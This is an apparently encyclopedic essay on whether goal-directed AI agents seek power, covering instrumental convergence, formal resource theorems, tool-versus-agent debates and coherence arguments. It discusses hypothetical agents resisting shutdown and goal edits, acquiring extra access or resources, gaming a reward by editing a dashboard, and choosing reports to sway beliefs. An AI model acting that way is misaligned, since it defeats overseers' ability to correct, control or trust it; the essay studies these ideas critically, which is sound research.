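# Agency structure and instrumental power-seeking in advanced AI agents

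## The question and its terms

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues objectives by taking actions, such as running programs, sending messages, spending money or moving a robot, and adjusts what it does next based on the results. Many arguments about the risks of advanced AI hold that a capable agent will try to gain power whatever its objective is, because power helps with almost any objective. These arguments usually assume an agent that plans far ahead, pursues one goal consistently and picks whatever action serves that goal best. Real AI systems may or may not resemble this agent. This raises a question that researchers have debated in various forms since 2008: does making an AI agent more goal-directed, or giving it a cleaner goal, make it more likely to seek power?

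Part of the difficulty is the vocabulary. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) set out the case for concern premise by premise. He identified confusion about agency and planning as one of the most likely ways for arguments of this type, including his own, to mislead.

### Goals and power

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. In this literature, "wants" does not imply feelings. Most people value survival as a final goal. An artificial agent might not, but if its goal concerns the future, it can usually do more to achieve that goal if it still exists, which gives it an instrumental reason to survive. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the thesis that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental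 goals, such as survival and acquiring resources.

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) makes this precise in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Each strategy open to an agent gives some probability to each possible outcome, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of these probability distributions. A destroyed agent has only one, the distribution over what happens without it. A surviving agent can, with a little idealisation, get that same distribution by doing nothing, and it can also choose others, so survival gives it more power. Money, energy and computing time are similarly forms of power, because they raise the chance of success at nearly anything.

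Carlsmith uses "power" to mean whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, which makes it close to true by definition that power is useful. Tarsney defines power in terms of options, so someone still has to show that the extra options are worth having for the agent in question. Sometimes they are not, because an agent that can already secure the outcome it likes best gains nothing from having more options.

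Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) distinguishes three ways an agent can come to hold power. It may pursue power as a means, want power as an end, or get power without aiming at it, perhaps because humans hand it over or because the agent trades shares very well without understanding how its winnings affect society. Instrumental power-seeking is gaining or keeping power because it serves some other goal, while intrinsic power-seeking comes from a trained or copied tendency, without the agent working out that power serves another goal. Ngo points out that evolution gave humans a direct drive towards power, so it is hard to tell how much human ambition comes from reasoning about the uses of power.

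Something similar could happen in AI training. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argues in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* that many useful tasks involve acquiring power, that training will repeatedly reinforce the actions that acquire it, and that there is a decent chance the reinforced circuits end up favouring power for the AI itself. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that this is still the ordinary instrumental drive. He argued that keeping some savings or spare computing capacity is prudent even for an agent that cannot say what it will use them for, and that every agent must at some level stop deliberating and act. He added that a muscle also "intrinsically" contracts when the signal comes, yet its movement is still a means to something. According to a commenter, Turner answered that the behaviour he means carries out no broader plan at all.

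I would not call this purely verbal, one might say, if the two accounts predict different things, and they seem to.

An agent that seeks power only as a means should stop seeking it once it no longer helps with the agent's goal, whereas an agent trained into a preference for power itself should continue. If power-seeking comes mostly from reasoning about means, a system that does less of this reasoning should seek power less, but if it comes from habit, even a poor planner may seek power.

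### Four properties that often travel together

Writers on AI risk often slide between calling a system "agentic", "coherent" and "goal-directed". At least four properties hide in such phrases:

- Goal-directedness is the degree to which an agent's behaviour adapts to new circumstances so as to keep promoting some outcome.
- Coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit together as the pursuit of one consistent set of preferences.
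- Cleanness is a matter of internal structure. In a clean agent the goal is separable from the reasoning that serves it, so that an engineer could change one without the other. In a messy agent, goal-directed behaviour arises from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires. The terms come from Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of his longer report *Scheming AIs* (2023).
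- Goal scope is how much of the world, and how long a stretch of time, a goal concerns.

A thermostat separates its goal from the rest of its mechanism about as cleanly as a device can. The dial sets the target, and turning it from 19 degrees to 22 changes nothing else in the mechanism. But a thermostat is only weakly goal-directed. If someone leaves a window open, it runs the heating and can do nothing about the window. Carlsmith excludes thermostats from his class of planning agents because they do nothing close to choosing actions with a model of the world.

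A chess program adapts to whatever the opponent plays, and its moves within the game serve a single end, but its scope is limited to the board. The same is true of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which Carlsmith counts as a planner without "strategic awareness", meaning a model of the world good enough to predict what power over people would bring. AlphaGo cannot plan to prevent someone from unplugging the computer, because its model contains only stones and a grid.

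People are almost the opposite. They can take on nearly any task, and some work toward results centuries away, but their structure is messy and their coherence is uneven. In Carlsmith's example, someone has no desire for cookies until they walk past the jar, then grabs one without deciding to.

Ngo divides agency more finely, into six separate spectrums: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (judging plans by their outcomes), scale, coherence and flexibility. A calculator probably has none of these. A satellite navigator has a little consequentialism, since it reroutes drivers around traffic. His "scale" is goal scope, and most of the rest falls under goal-directedness or coherence. His list omits cleanness, which suggests that one can easily discuss agency without asking how a system stores its goals.

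Of the four, goal-directedness has given researchers the most trouble. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) ties it to adapting to new circumstances and, probably, to selecting actions by their consequences. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has on a given task, with 0 for random performance and 1 for full use. This score does not penalize an agent for being bad at measuring blocks, even if it builds a worse tower as a result. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no one can measure the property objectively. Even if that is right, it is still useful to ask how a system behaves when its usual way of reaching an outcome is blocked.

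### Two meanings of "cleanly specified"

"Give the AI a clean goal" can mean that the designers should state clearly what counts as success. It can also mean that the finished agent should hold its goal in a separate, replaceable part, a requirement that neither implies nor follows from the first.

A designer can define victory in a computer game precisely and train a network to achieve it, but the network may or may not contain anything like a stored goal of winning. Carlsmith regards it as an open question how far AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, represents the long-term consequences of its moves. Conversely, a planning program might read its objective from a text file that says "make the customers happy". This goal is clearly separate from the rest of the program, since anyone can swap the file, but it is very vague. Ngo draws a related distinction between an agent's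 design objectives, which are what its makers selected it to do well at, and the goals the agent itself has.

The claim that clean goals make AI safer, or more dangerous, needs scrutiny because "clean" can mean either clearly stated or separable from the AI's abilities. A clearly stated goal can include limits, such as a deadline or a list of forbidden methods. A separable goal makes it easier to direct the same abilities toward a different goal, whether good or bad.

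### Expected utility

The standard mathematical picture of an agent uses utility, a number that expresses how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the example of a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, its expected utility is

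0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

A mouse that always heads for the cheese gets an expected utility of 1. Unlike the erratic mouse, it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser, which always picks the option with the highest expected utility. A satisficer accepts any option that meets a set threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5, it could accept the erratic mouse's policy.

The erratic mouse is still somewhat goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by how much better a utility function predicts behaviour than chance does. This mouse scores 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that reliably seeks the cheese and 0 for one that moves at random. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the same utility function predicts its behaviour just as well.

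As Tarsney notes, a maximiser can rank outcomes in any way, but by definition it has no notion of "good enough". If a further step would raise its expected utility from 0.980 to 0.981, after accounting for every drawback its utility function includes, the maximiser takes that step.

### How training shapes goals

Engineers seldom write goals into modern AI systems by hand. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a scoring procedure gives the action a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The reward selects among behaviours without directly setting a motive, and several motives may produce the same behaviour.

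Either step can go wrong. Reward misspecification means that the reward favours something the designers did not want. For example, if an agent's reward depends on the spending figure on a dashboard, it may learn to edit the dashboard. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct. The model learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training but leads to different behaviour in new situations.

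The scope of a model's goals can misgeneralise. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within ten minutes, or as many coins as possible over all time. Training that responds only to the first ten minutes doesn't directly push the model to care about anything later, but it may not remove such a concern either. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which never selected anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years on, yet produced some people who care about those effects. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other motives that training might produce. An AI might want high reward on its current task, reinforcement for each individual action, or to be deployed.

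### One agent, built three ways

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a single instruction: keep our computing costs under budget for the next three months. The budget is $300,000. The agent can switch off idle servers, move jobs to cheaper hours and write to staff. The company could have built it in any of these ways:

- (a) An explicit maximiser. One component stores the goal. Another estimates, for each possible plan, the probability that spending will end below $300,000, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest probability.
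- (b) A bounded task-doer. The agent looks for a plan that is likely enough to work, uses the permissions that came with the job, and stops when the three months are over.
- (c) A tangle of trained habits. Practice on thousands of office tasks has left the agent with a stock of tendencies: turn off idle machines, query odd invoices, ask for missing permissions, finish what it has started. No component stores the budget as a goal, though the habits together usually keep spending down.

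The instruction is equally clear in every case, and in an ordinary week an auditor might not be able to tell from the logs which agent the company had bought.

In the fifth week, an administrator offers the agent wider access, covering the purchasing system and every department's accounts. In the eighth week, the administrator announces that the company will switch the agent off on Friday, with more than a month of the job left. Does the agent accept the access, and does it do anything about the shutdown? The maximiser's choices depend largely on whether the access improves its odds of success and on who would look after the budget after the shutdown. The task-doer's choices depend partly on whether the limits on its task also limit the means it may use. What the tangle of habits does may depend on whether its habit of finishing a job or its habit of deferring to an administrator is stronger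 at the time.

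## Maximising agents and AI without agency, 2008–2019

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) set out to show that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. The paper appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, and Bostrom, who built on it, called it pioneering. Omohundro's "drives" are tendencies that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, even though doing so helps most people get much of what they want.

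### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro's running example is a robot that wants to win as many games of chess as possible against good opponents. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, takes the argument in roughly this order:

1. Self-improvement. If the robot makes its search algorithm faster, it pays once and benefits in every later game. A change that accidentally altered its goal would last just as long, so the robot has reason to study its own workings before it touches them.
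2. An explicit goal. Later versions of the robot will modify themselves too. If their changes are to serve today's goal, the robot had better state that goal clearly, even if its designers left it buried in an algorithm. If it cares about both chess and checkers, it also needs weights for trading one against the other, and a utility function supplies them.
3. Consistent choice. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can spend all its money travelling in circles. A self-improving system has reason to remove such patterns before a rival exploits them. Omohundro relies here on a theorem that any agent safe from such exploitation behaves as if it maximised expected utility, an early use in this debate of the coherence arguments that later writers disputed.
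4. Protection of the goal. If someone edits the robot's utility function so that it also values checkers, it will play less chess. By its present standards that is a loss, so it resists the edit.
5. Self-protection. A robot that someone has unplugged wins no games.
6. Resources. More computing power means better chess, and money buys chess books and tutors.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes where the last two steps could lead. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug a robot, the robot has reason to kill the roboticist, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It also has reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro proposes giving such systems cooperative goals and constraining them with laws and enforcement, as societies do with human sociopaths.

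He presents the argument as applying to powerful AI of any design, including neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. But he begins by defining an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. This definition already includes a goal, planning and something close to maximisation. The robot must also know enough about the world to see that a hand moving towards the plug threatens its future games. Its goal is also unbounded, since there is always another game to win.

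Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the self-protection step to a conditional: if an agent's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play once it is turned off, it should try to stay on. The conditional is hard to fault, but many systems may not have a goal of this kind. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of positions it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs and of AlphaGo, but the goal of Omohundro's robot is to win games in the world, over time.

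Omohundro expects early systems to have tangled, implicit goals rather than ones designers built in cleanly, and he predicts that these systems will make themselves coherent through self-improvement. This step has a gap, because a system made of conflicting habits may not treat the conflict as a fault, and its habits may favour different repairs. To reorganise itself around a goal, it must already have something that functions as that goal. Bostrom is also more cautious, noting that an agent loses little by keeping some inconsistent beliefs if it refuses bets or expects to meet no cunning bookmaker, and that it saves the effort of correcting them.

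### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* pairs the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent could therefore reason superbly and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows minor exceptions. A very simple mind might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which goals engineers will find easy to build in or which ones training tends to produce.

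Bostrom's worry depends on both the orthogonality and convergence theses. A superintelligent agent's final goal may have nothing to do with human concerns (orthogonality), and the agent may still seek the matter, energy and security that people depend on (convergence). Without convergence, an agent whose goal was to count grains of sand might seek nothing beyond a beach. If orthogonality were false and intelligence brought humane values with it, advanced AI would still gather power, but for humane ends.

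In his convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that certain instrumental goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The inference needs care, because the drawbacks of pursuing a useful goal can outweigh the benefits. Bostrom lists exceptions for each of his five examples.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When the reason weakens, according to Bostrom |
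|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can work for a goal that concerns the future | Copies with the same goal can do the work |
| Goal-content integrity, meaning keeping the same final goals | A future self with the same goals will go on serving them | Other agents reward a change of goals, or part of the goal costs more to store than it is worth |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Reliable advice is at hand, or extra thinking costs too much |
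| Technological perfection | Better methods get more out of the same inputs | Development costs more than it returns |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any project | The agent cannot yet use them cheaply, or rivals already hold them |

Bostrom thinks that keeping its goal matters more to a software agent than surviving. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal continues to exist.

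His most dramatic conclusion, that an agent would seek unlimited resources, applies to a special case: a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals and the technology to send out self-replicating space probes using few resources. Even a goal limited in scope to one planet would give such an agent reason to harvest resources elsewhere, because it could use them to compute better plans for that planet and to defend it. Impatience would not necessarily stop it, because an agent that steadily discounts future benefits also discounts the resources it will later use to obtain them. A probe that would be worth launching today may therefore still look worth launching later.

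### A universe divided into regions

Up to this point the case was entirely verbal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of it into mathematics. They imagine a universe of n regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. When the agent halts, its utility is the sum of what it gets from the final state of each region:

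U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent picks a feasible strategy with the highest total. Regions affect one another only through its stock of resources.

An agent is indifferent to a region if its utility there is the same whatever state the region is in, so anything it does there is purely instrumental. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask whether such an agent will leave the region alone. Their answer depends on what they call a "cheap lunch", a course of action that returns the resources it borrows and produces something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually return the energy used to make them.

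If a cheap lunch in the region is compatible with an optimal strategy, at least one optimal strategy includes harvesting the region. This result is weak, because an equally good strategy might leave the region untouched. The next theorem gives a condition under which every optimal strategy harvests the region. Let u be the most total utility the agent can get from all the other regions without this region's resources. The condition is that those resources would enable it to get more than u there. A strategy that takes nothing from the region can achieve at most u elsewhere, and the region itself contributes the same utility either way, so the agent can always do better by harvesting.

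A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Suppose the agent can reach a total of 10 units of utility elsewhere without the region's resources and 14 with them. If the state of the region can change the agent's utility by at most 3 units, the agent will harvest the region's resources, because the gain of 4 is larger than anything it could lose there. If the state of the region can change its utility by as much as 5 units, the theorem does not determine whether it will harvest them.

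To illustrate this, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a "Bit Universe", in which every region is a string of 0s and 1s. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region of four 0s and is indifferent to a neighbouring region of four bits. If it leaves the neighbouring region alone, the best it can do is burn two of its own 0s to flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns all four bits in the neighbouring region, it can flip all four of its own and score 4.

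Even if the agent cares about the neighbouring region, it sets the bits there to 1 or burns them until at most one 0 remains. If people lived there and valued a particular pattern of 0s and 1s, they would lose it in either case.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer earlier critics. Mark Waser had argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would become ethical, because cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal. In the model, an agent trades only as long as trade brings in more than force would. Frank Tipler had suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful AI would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere gives an agent no reason to leave Earth's resources unused. A square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day, and an agent would forgo this energy only if collecting it used up more than it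 yielded.

These replies are valid within the model, but the model makes it easy for the agent to take resources. Extra resources never hurt the agent, and it can foresee the results of every strategy, including how any people in a region will react. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that such foresight amounts to near-omniscience, and that the model cannot predict when a limited agent would start to behave this way. The model also places the agent outside its universe, so it handles survival only crudely. Because utility depends on final states, the model cannot directly express a rule against a certain method, such as "do not take what belongs to others". Theorems from 2019 onwards use the Markov decision process, a more standard model of step-by-step choice. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, counts the regional model among the results whose scope he disputes. The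 philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has used decision theory to examine the convergence thesis itself.

### One hundred paperclips

Omohundro's robot is designed to maximise its number of wins, so a natural response is to give an AI a goal it can finish. Suppose an agent's goal is to have at least 100 paperclips. Its utility is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so a plan's expected utility equals its probability of success. That probability is 0.95 if the agent starts bending wire straight away, and 0.99 if it first secures backup resources, such as a second machine and a reserve of wire.

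A maximiser secures the backup to gain the extra 0.04, because its goal doesn't penalise taking the resources. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.9 can accept either plan, so it need not take anything extra.

An agent that maximises expected utility may not stop when the probability that it has achieved its goal reaches 0.99. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no alternative offers higher expected utility. A modest goal therefore does not remove the incentive to acquire resources, because the agent can always try to become more certain that it has succeeded.

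Other changes to the example do affect the agent's choice. If its utility function subtracts 0.05 for taking the backup resources, the maximiser goes without them, because the penalty exceeds the gain of 0.04. Opposition can also deter it. Suppose that trying to take the backup carries some risk that a supervisor shuts the agent down before it makes any paperclips. The backup plan then succeeds with probability 0.99 × (1 − risk), which falls below 0.95 once the risk passes about 4%. A weak agent under close supervision would therefore do better to make paperclips without the backup. If the same agent became skilled enough to bring the risk down to 1%, it would try to take the backup, even though its goal had not changed.

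Satisficing is not a guarantee either. A satisficer that considers plans one at a time will take the backup if the first acceptable plan happens to include it, and it must take the backup if its designers raise the threshold to 0.97. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that one sure way to pass a threshold is to build a powerful agent to do the job, which the satisficing rule allows. The rule removes the pressure to acquire ever more resources but does not give the agent a preference for restraint.

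### Tools instead of agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the premise that advanced AI would be an agent. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critical 2012 review of the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he complained that Omohundro's definition of AI already included goals. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not try to get users to drive anywhere. Users who dislike the route can ignore it or change the settings.

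Karnofsky distinguished agents from tools by their instructions. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Since programmers can usually separate calculating from executing, he thought people should picture very advanced AI as a tool by default. He expected such a tool to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, because a system with no overarching aim has no reason to deceive its users.

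The proposal depends on the AI having the internal structure Karnofsky imagines, in which engineers can separate evaluating actions from performing them. This resembles clean goal-directedness, although the separable part is the execution of plans instead of the goal. Karnofsky granted that some routes to advanced AI, such as copying and enhancing a human brain without understanding it, might not allow this separation.

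Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that the danger could lie in the calculation itself. Google Maps does not check every route, and no system could check every plan for curing a disease. It would have to invent plans, which is closer to original research than to looking up a road. People would then struggle to judge the results. Even for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If the designers then told the system to choose plans that people will understand, it would start to select its outputs for their effects on people's beliefs. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of an illness. The system reports that death is certain and near, which leads the patient to commit suicide and so ends the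 illness at no cost.

This argument applies to a system that chooses its reports by their effects. It has less force against one that chooses a plan by one standard and prints it by a fixed procedure, as Karnofsky intended, though complicated plans would still be hard to explain. *Tools want to become agents* raises a problem that would remain even if the AI reported its plan honestly. The AI is itself an unusually powerful resource, so when a user asks for the most effective plan within the available resources, the best plan may be to let the AI act.

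Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally asks for permission. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking anyone. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they interact with.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, developed this into an argument about competition. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed unless the person is removed. The person also contributes less as programs improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Customers also want to reach their destination more than they want directions. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and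 fear of rare disasters could slow the shift from tools to agents.

Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiments to run. AlphaGo began by predicting the moves of human players, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that weren't in the human games. He adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when actions help.

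A sceptic might, with some reason, find the commercial argument stronger than this one. Gwern counts very small choices as actions, including a network's choice of which parts of an image to examine closely. Such choices can improve a system's answers without giving it any goals about the future. His examples support the claim that selection and feedback make AI more capable, but most of them involve goals that end with a single computation or game. They do not establish that the most capable systems must have goals of wide scope.

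K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers another way to get general ability without a single general agent. In Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", many systems each do a bounded job, and together they cover everything a general intelligence could do, including developing further services. In Gwern's summary, Drexler accepts that agency has benefits but still expects narrow tools to win economically. Drexler's claim is about how the abilities are organised, and the services can act in the world. He also did not regard agents as harmless or irrelevant. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

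By December 2026 the leading companies' models routinely work as agents, alone or in teams. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the commercial reason Gwern had predicted: users want agents, so building them makes business sense. Karnofsky's forecast that tools would be the normal form of advanced AI has fared badly, though his technical point has held up better, since the same language model can suggest a command in a chat window or run it, depending on the software around it. Companies have increasingly chosen to let the model run commands.

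It is harder to judge whether Drexler was right. These agents do a lot of bounded work, such as fixing a program or preparing a report, under permissions that someone else sets. In that respect they resemble his services, though a single general model often does jobs that he would have divided among specialised systems. Customers can also want agents without wanting maximisers. A company that wants its computing bill below $300,000 has good reason to buy an agent that acts without asking at every step, but it gains little from one that keeps acquiring access to raise the chance of success from 99% to 99.9%. However, a developer that trains agents on success rates alone would be rewarding that behaviour.

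## Whether competence makes an agent coherent, 2015–2025

Companies have commercial reasons to build agents, but those reasons don't determine how consistent the agents' choices will be. According to one argument, competence will make them consistent. An agent whose choices conflict wastes things it values, and a very capable agent would not do that, so it will behave like an expected-utility maximiser whatever its designers intended. Omohundro relied on a version of this argument in 2008, and its best-known informal statement is Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). If the argument is sound, people can predict something important about advanced AI without knowing how it will be built.

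### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with A.

1. It pays 1 dollar to swap A for C.
2. It pays 1 dollar to swap C for B.
3. It pays 1 dollar to swap B for A.

The agent is back where it started but 3 dollars poorer, and a trader can repeat the same trades to take another 3 dollars. Philosophers and economists call this sequence a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (here, refusing every trade) would have been better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

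Any consistent ranking of the three avoids the loss, so the argument does not determine which one the agent should like best. Yudkowsky extends the argument from rankings to exchange rates. In his example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, a loss of 3 apples. She treated an orange as worth at least 4 apples in the first trade but gave oranges up for less in the later ones, so no single exchange rate would have led her to make all three trades.

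Probabilities need similar consistency. In a slightly adapted version of a famous experiment, the Allais paradox, most people choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also choose a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. Write u for utility and set u($0) at 0. The two choices then imply

u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m)

0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m).

Doubling both sides of the second line gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first. Yudkowsky shows how to take money from someone with these preferences. A coin toss decides whether they get to play, and a switch decides which prize they play for. Before the toss, they pay a penny to set the switch to the $5 million gamble. If they win the toss, they face the original choice, so they pay another penny to switch back to the certain $1 million.

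Yudkowsky calls these illustrations rather than proofs, and for the real support he refers readers to harder results such as the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. He also accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argues that people may be unable to spot the mistakes of a machine much more capable than they are, in which case it will look coherent to them anyway.

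The conclusion concerns only behaviour. If a hospital administrator saves as many lives as possible on a fixed budget, he must act as though he put a consistent price on a life, but he may never have let himself think of a number. So even if the argument succeeds, an agent whose behaviour is perfectly coherent could still have messy internal workings.

### The four axioms

The theorem that people most often connect with this argument comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent choosing between lotteries, which are options that give each possible outcome some probability. The agent's choices fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

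- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence. If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.
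- Continuity. If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is high enough, and will keep Y when that chance is low enough. No outcome is so bad that the agent refuses every gamble that might lead to it.

The cyclic trader violates Transitivity, and the people in the Allais experiment violate Independence. Completeness seems the least questionable of the four axioms, and for years it got the least attention in the debate about AI.

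### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted for the sake of argument that capable agents maximise expected utility and asked what would follow. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he answered that almost nothing would. Take any agent at all and write down its history, the full sequence of situations it meets and actions it takes. Now define

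U(history) = 1 for the history the agent actually produces, and 0 for every other.

The agent maximises this function perfectly. A robot that only twitches is a maximiser in this sense, and so is the agent that keeps paying to swap A, C and B, if it values the sequence of swaps. Money and security would help the twitching robot only insofar as they kept it twitching. Knowing that an agent is coherent is therefore not enough to predict whether it will seek power.

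Some preferences over histories are ordinary, even if utility functions like these look like cheating. Katja Grace's 2021 essay for AI Impacts, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays for a series of flights and ends up at home. The traveller wanted the trip, so is not worried that the airline could claim to have pumped money out of them.

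One could rule out such cases by letting utility depend only on the state of the world at a moment, which would make the circular trades a plain loss. But this would also exclude an agent that cares about keeping promises, or about not having been the first to cheat a partner, and no theorem shows that capable agents cannot care about such things. A defender of the original argument can reply that training will remove the strange preferences, because developers grade their systems on results, and a system that trades in circles gets poor results. This seems right, but it is a claim about how people train AI, and the coherence argument was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

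Useful systems also don't need to have preferences about the state of the whole world. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* describes a trading agent that copies whatever a profit-maximising trader would do, but makes no trade if that trade would be illegal. A utility function over actions fits this agent exactly. Superhuman chess programs, which consider only legal moves, are another example. According to the essay, profits are easier to grade than the legality of each trade, so developers who want the constrained agent may have to pay more for it. The mathematics of preference doesn't help predict whether they will, because that depends on costs and incentives.

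### Coherence as a pressure

Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's reasoning technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and goal-directedness. In a reply of this kind, Grace agrees that coherent behaviour need not logically be goal-directed, but claims that the disadvantages of incoherence still make goal-directed behaviour more likely.

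For example, suppose the budget agent made of trained habits has one habit that shuts down idle servers every evening and another that restarts any server a colleague might want in the morning, and each restart costs money. Once the company or the agent notices the waste, it has a reason to resolve the conflict. Whether the resolution favours saving money or keeping servers ready, the agent will afterwards promote that outcome more steadily. Coming to value the nightly routine for its own sake would be equally coherent, but nobody would expect the agent to resolve the conflict that way.

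This thesis is more modest than the one Shah attacked, and more believable. It assumes an agent that already has something like goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states explicitly that the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart, so some possible systems face no pressure to become coherent. The pressure also need not broaden an agent's goals. Removing the conflict over the servers does not make the agent care about costs beyond the three months of its job, and does not by itself give it a reason to want access to the purchasing system. Greater coherence could make an agent with far-reaching goals more dangerous and an agent with modest goals more reliable.

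### How much exploitation costs

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosopher Adam Bales splits the argument into three claims: that an agent which breaks any of the four axioms is open to a guaranteed loss, that advanced AI will not be open to such losses, and that learning this would help people predict what AI will do. He rejects all three. Against the third, he gives a version of Shah's point: an agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple may simply want a banana at one time and a carrot at the next.

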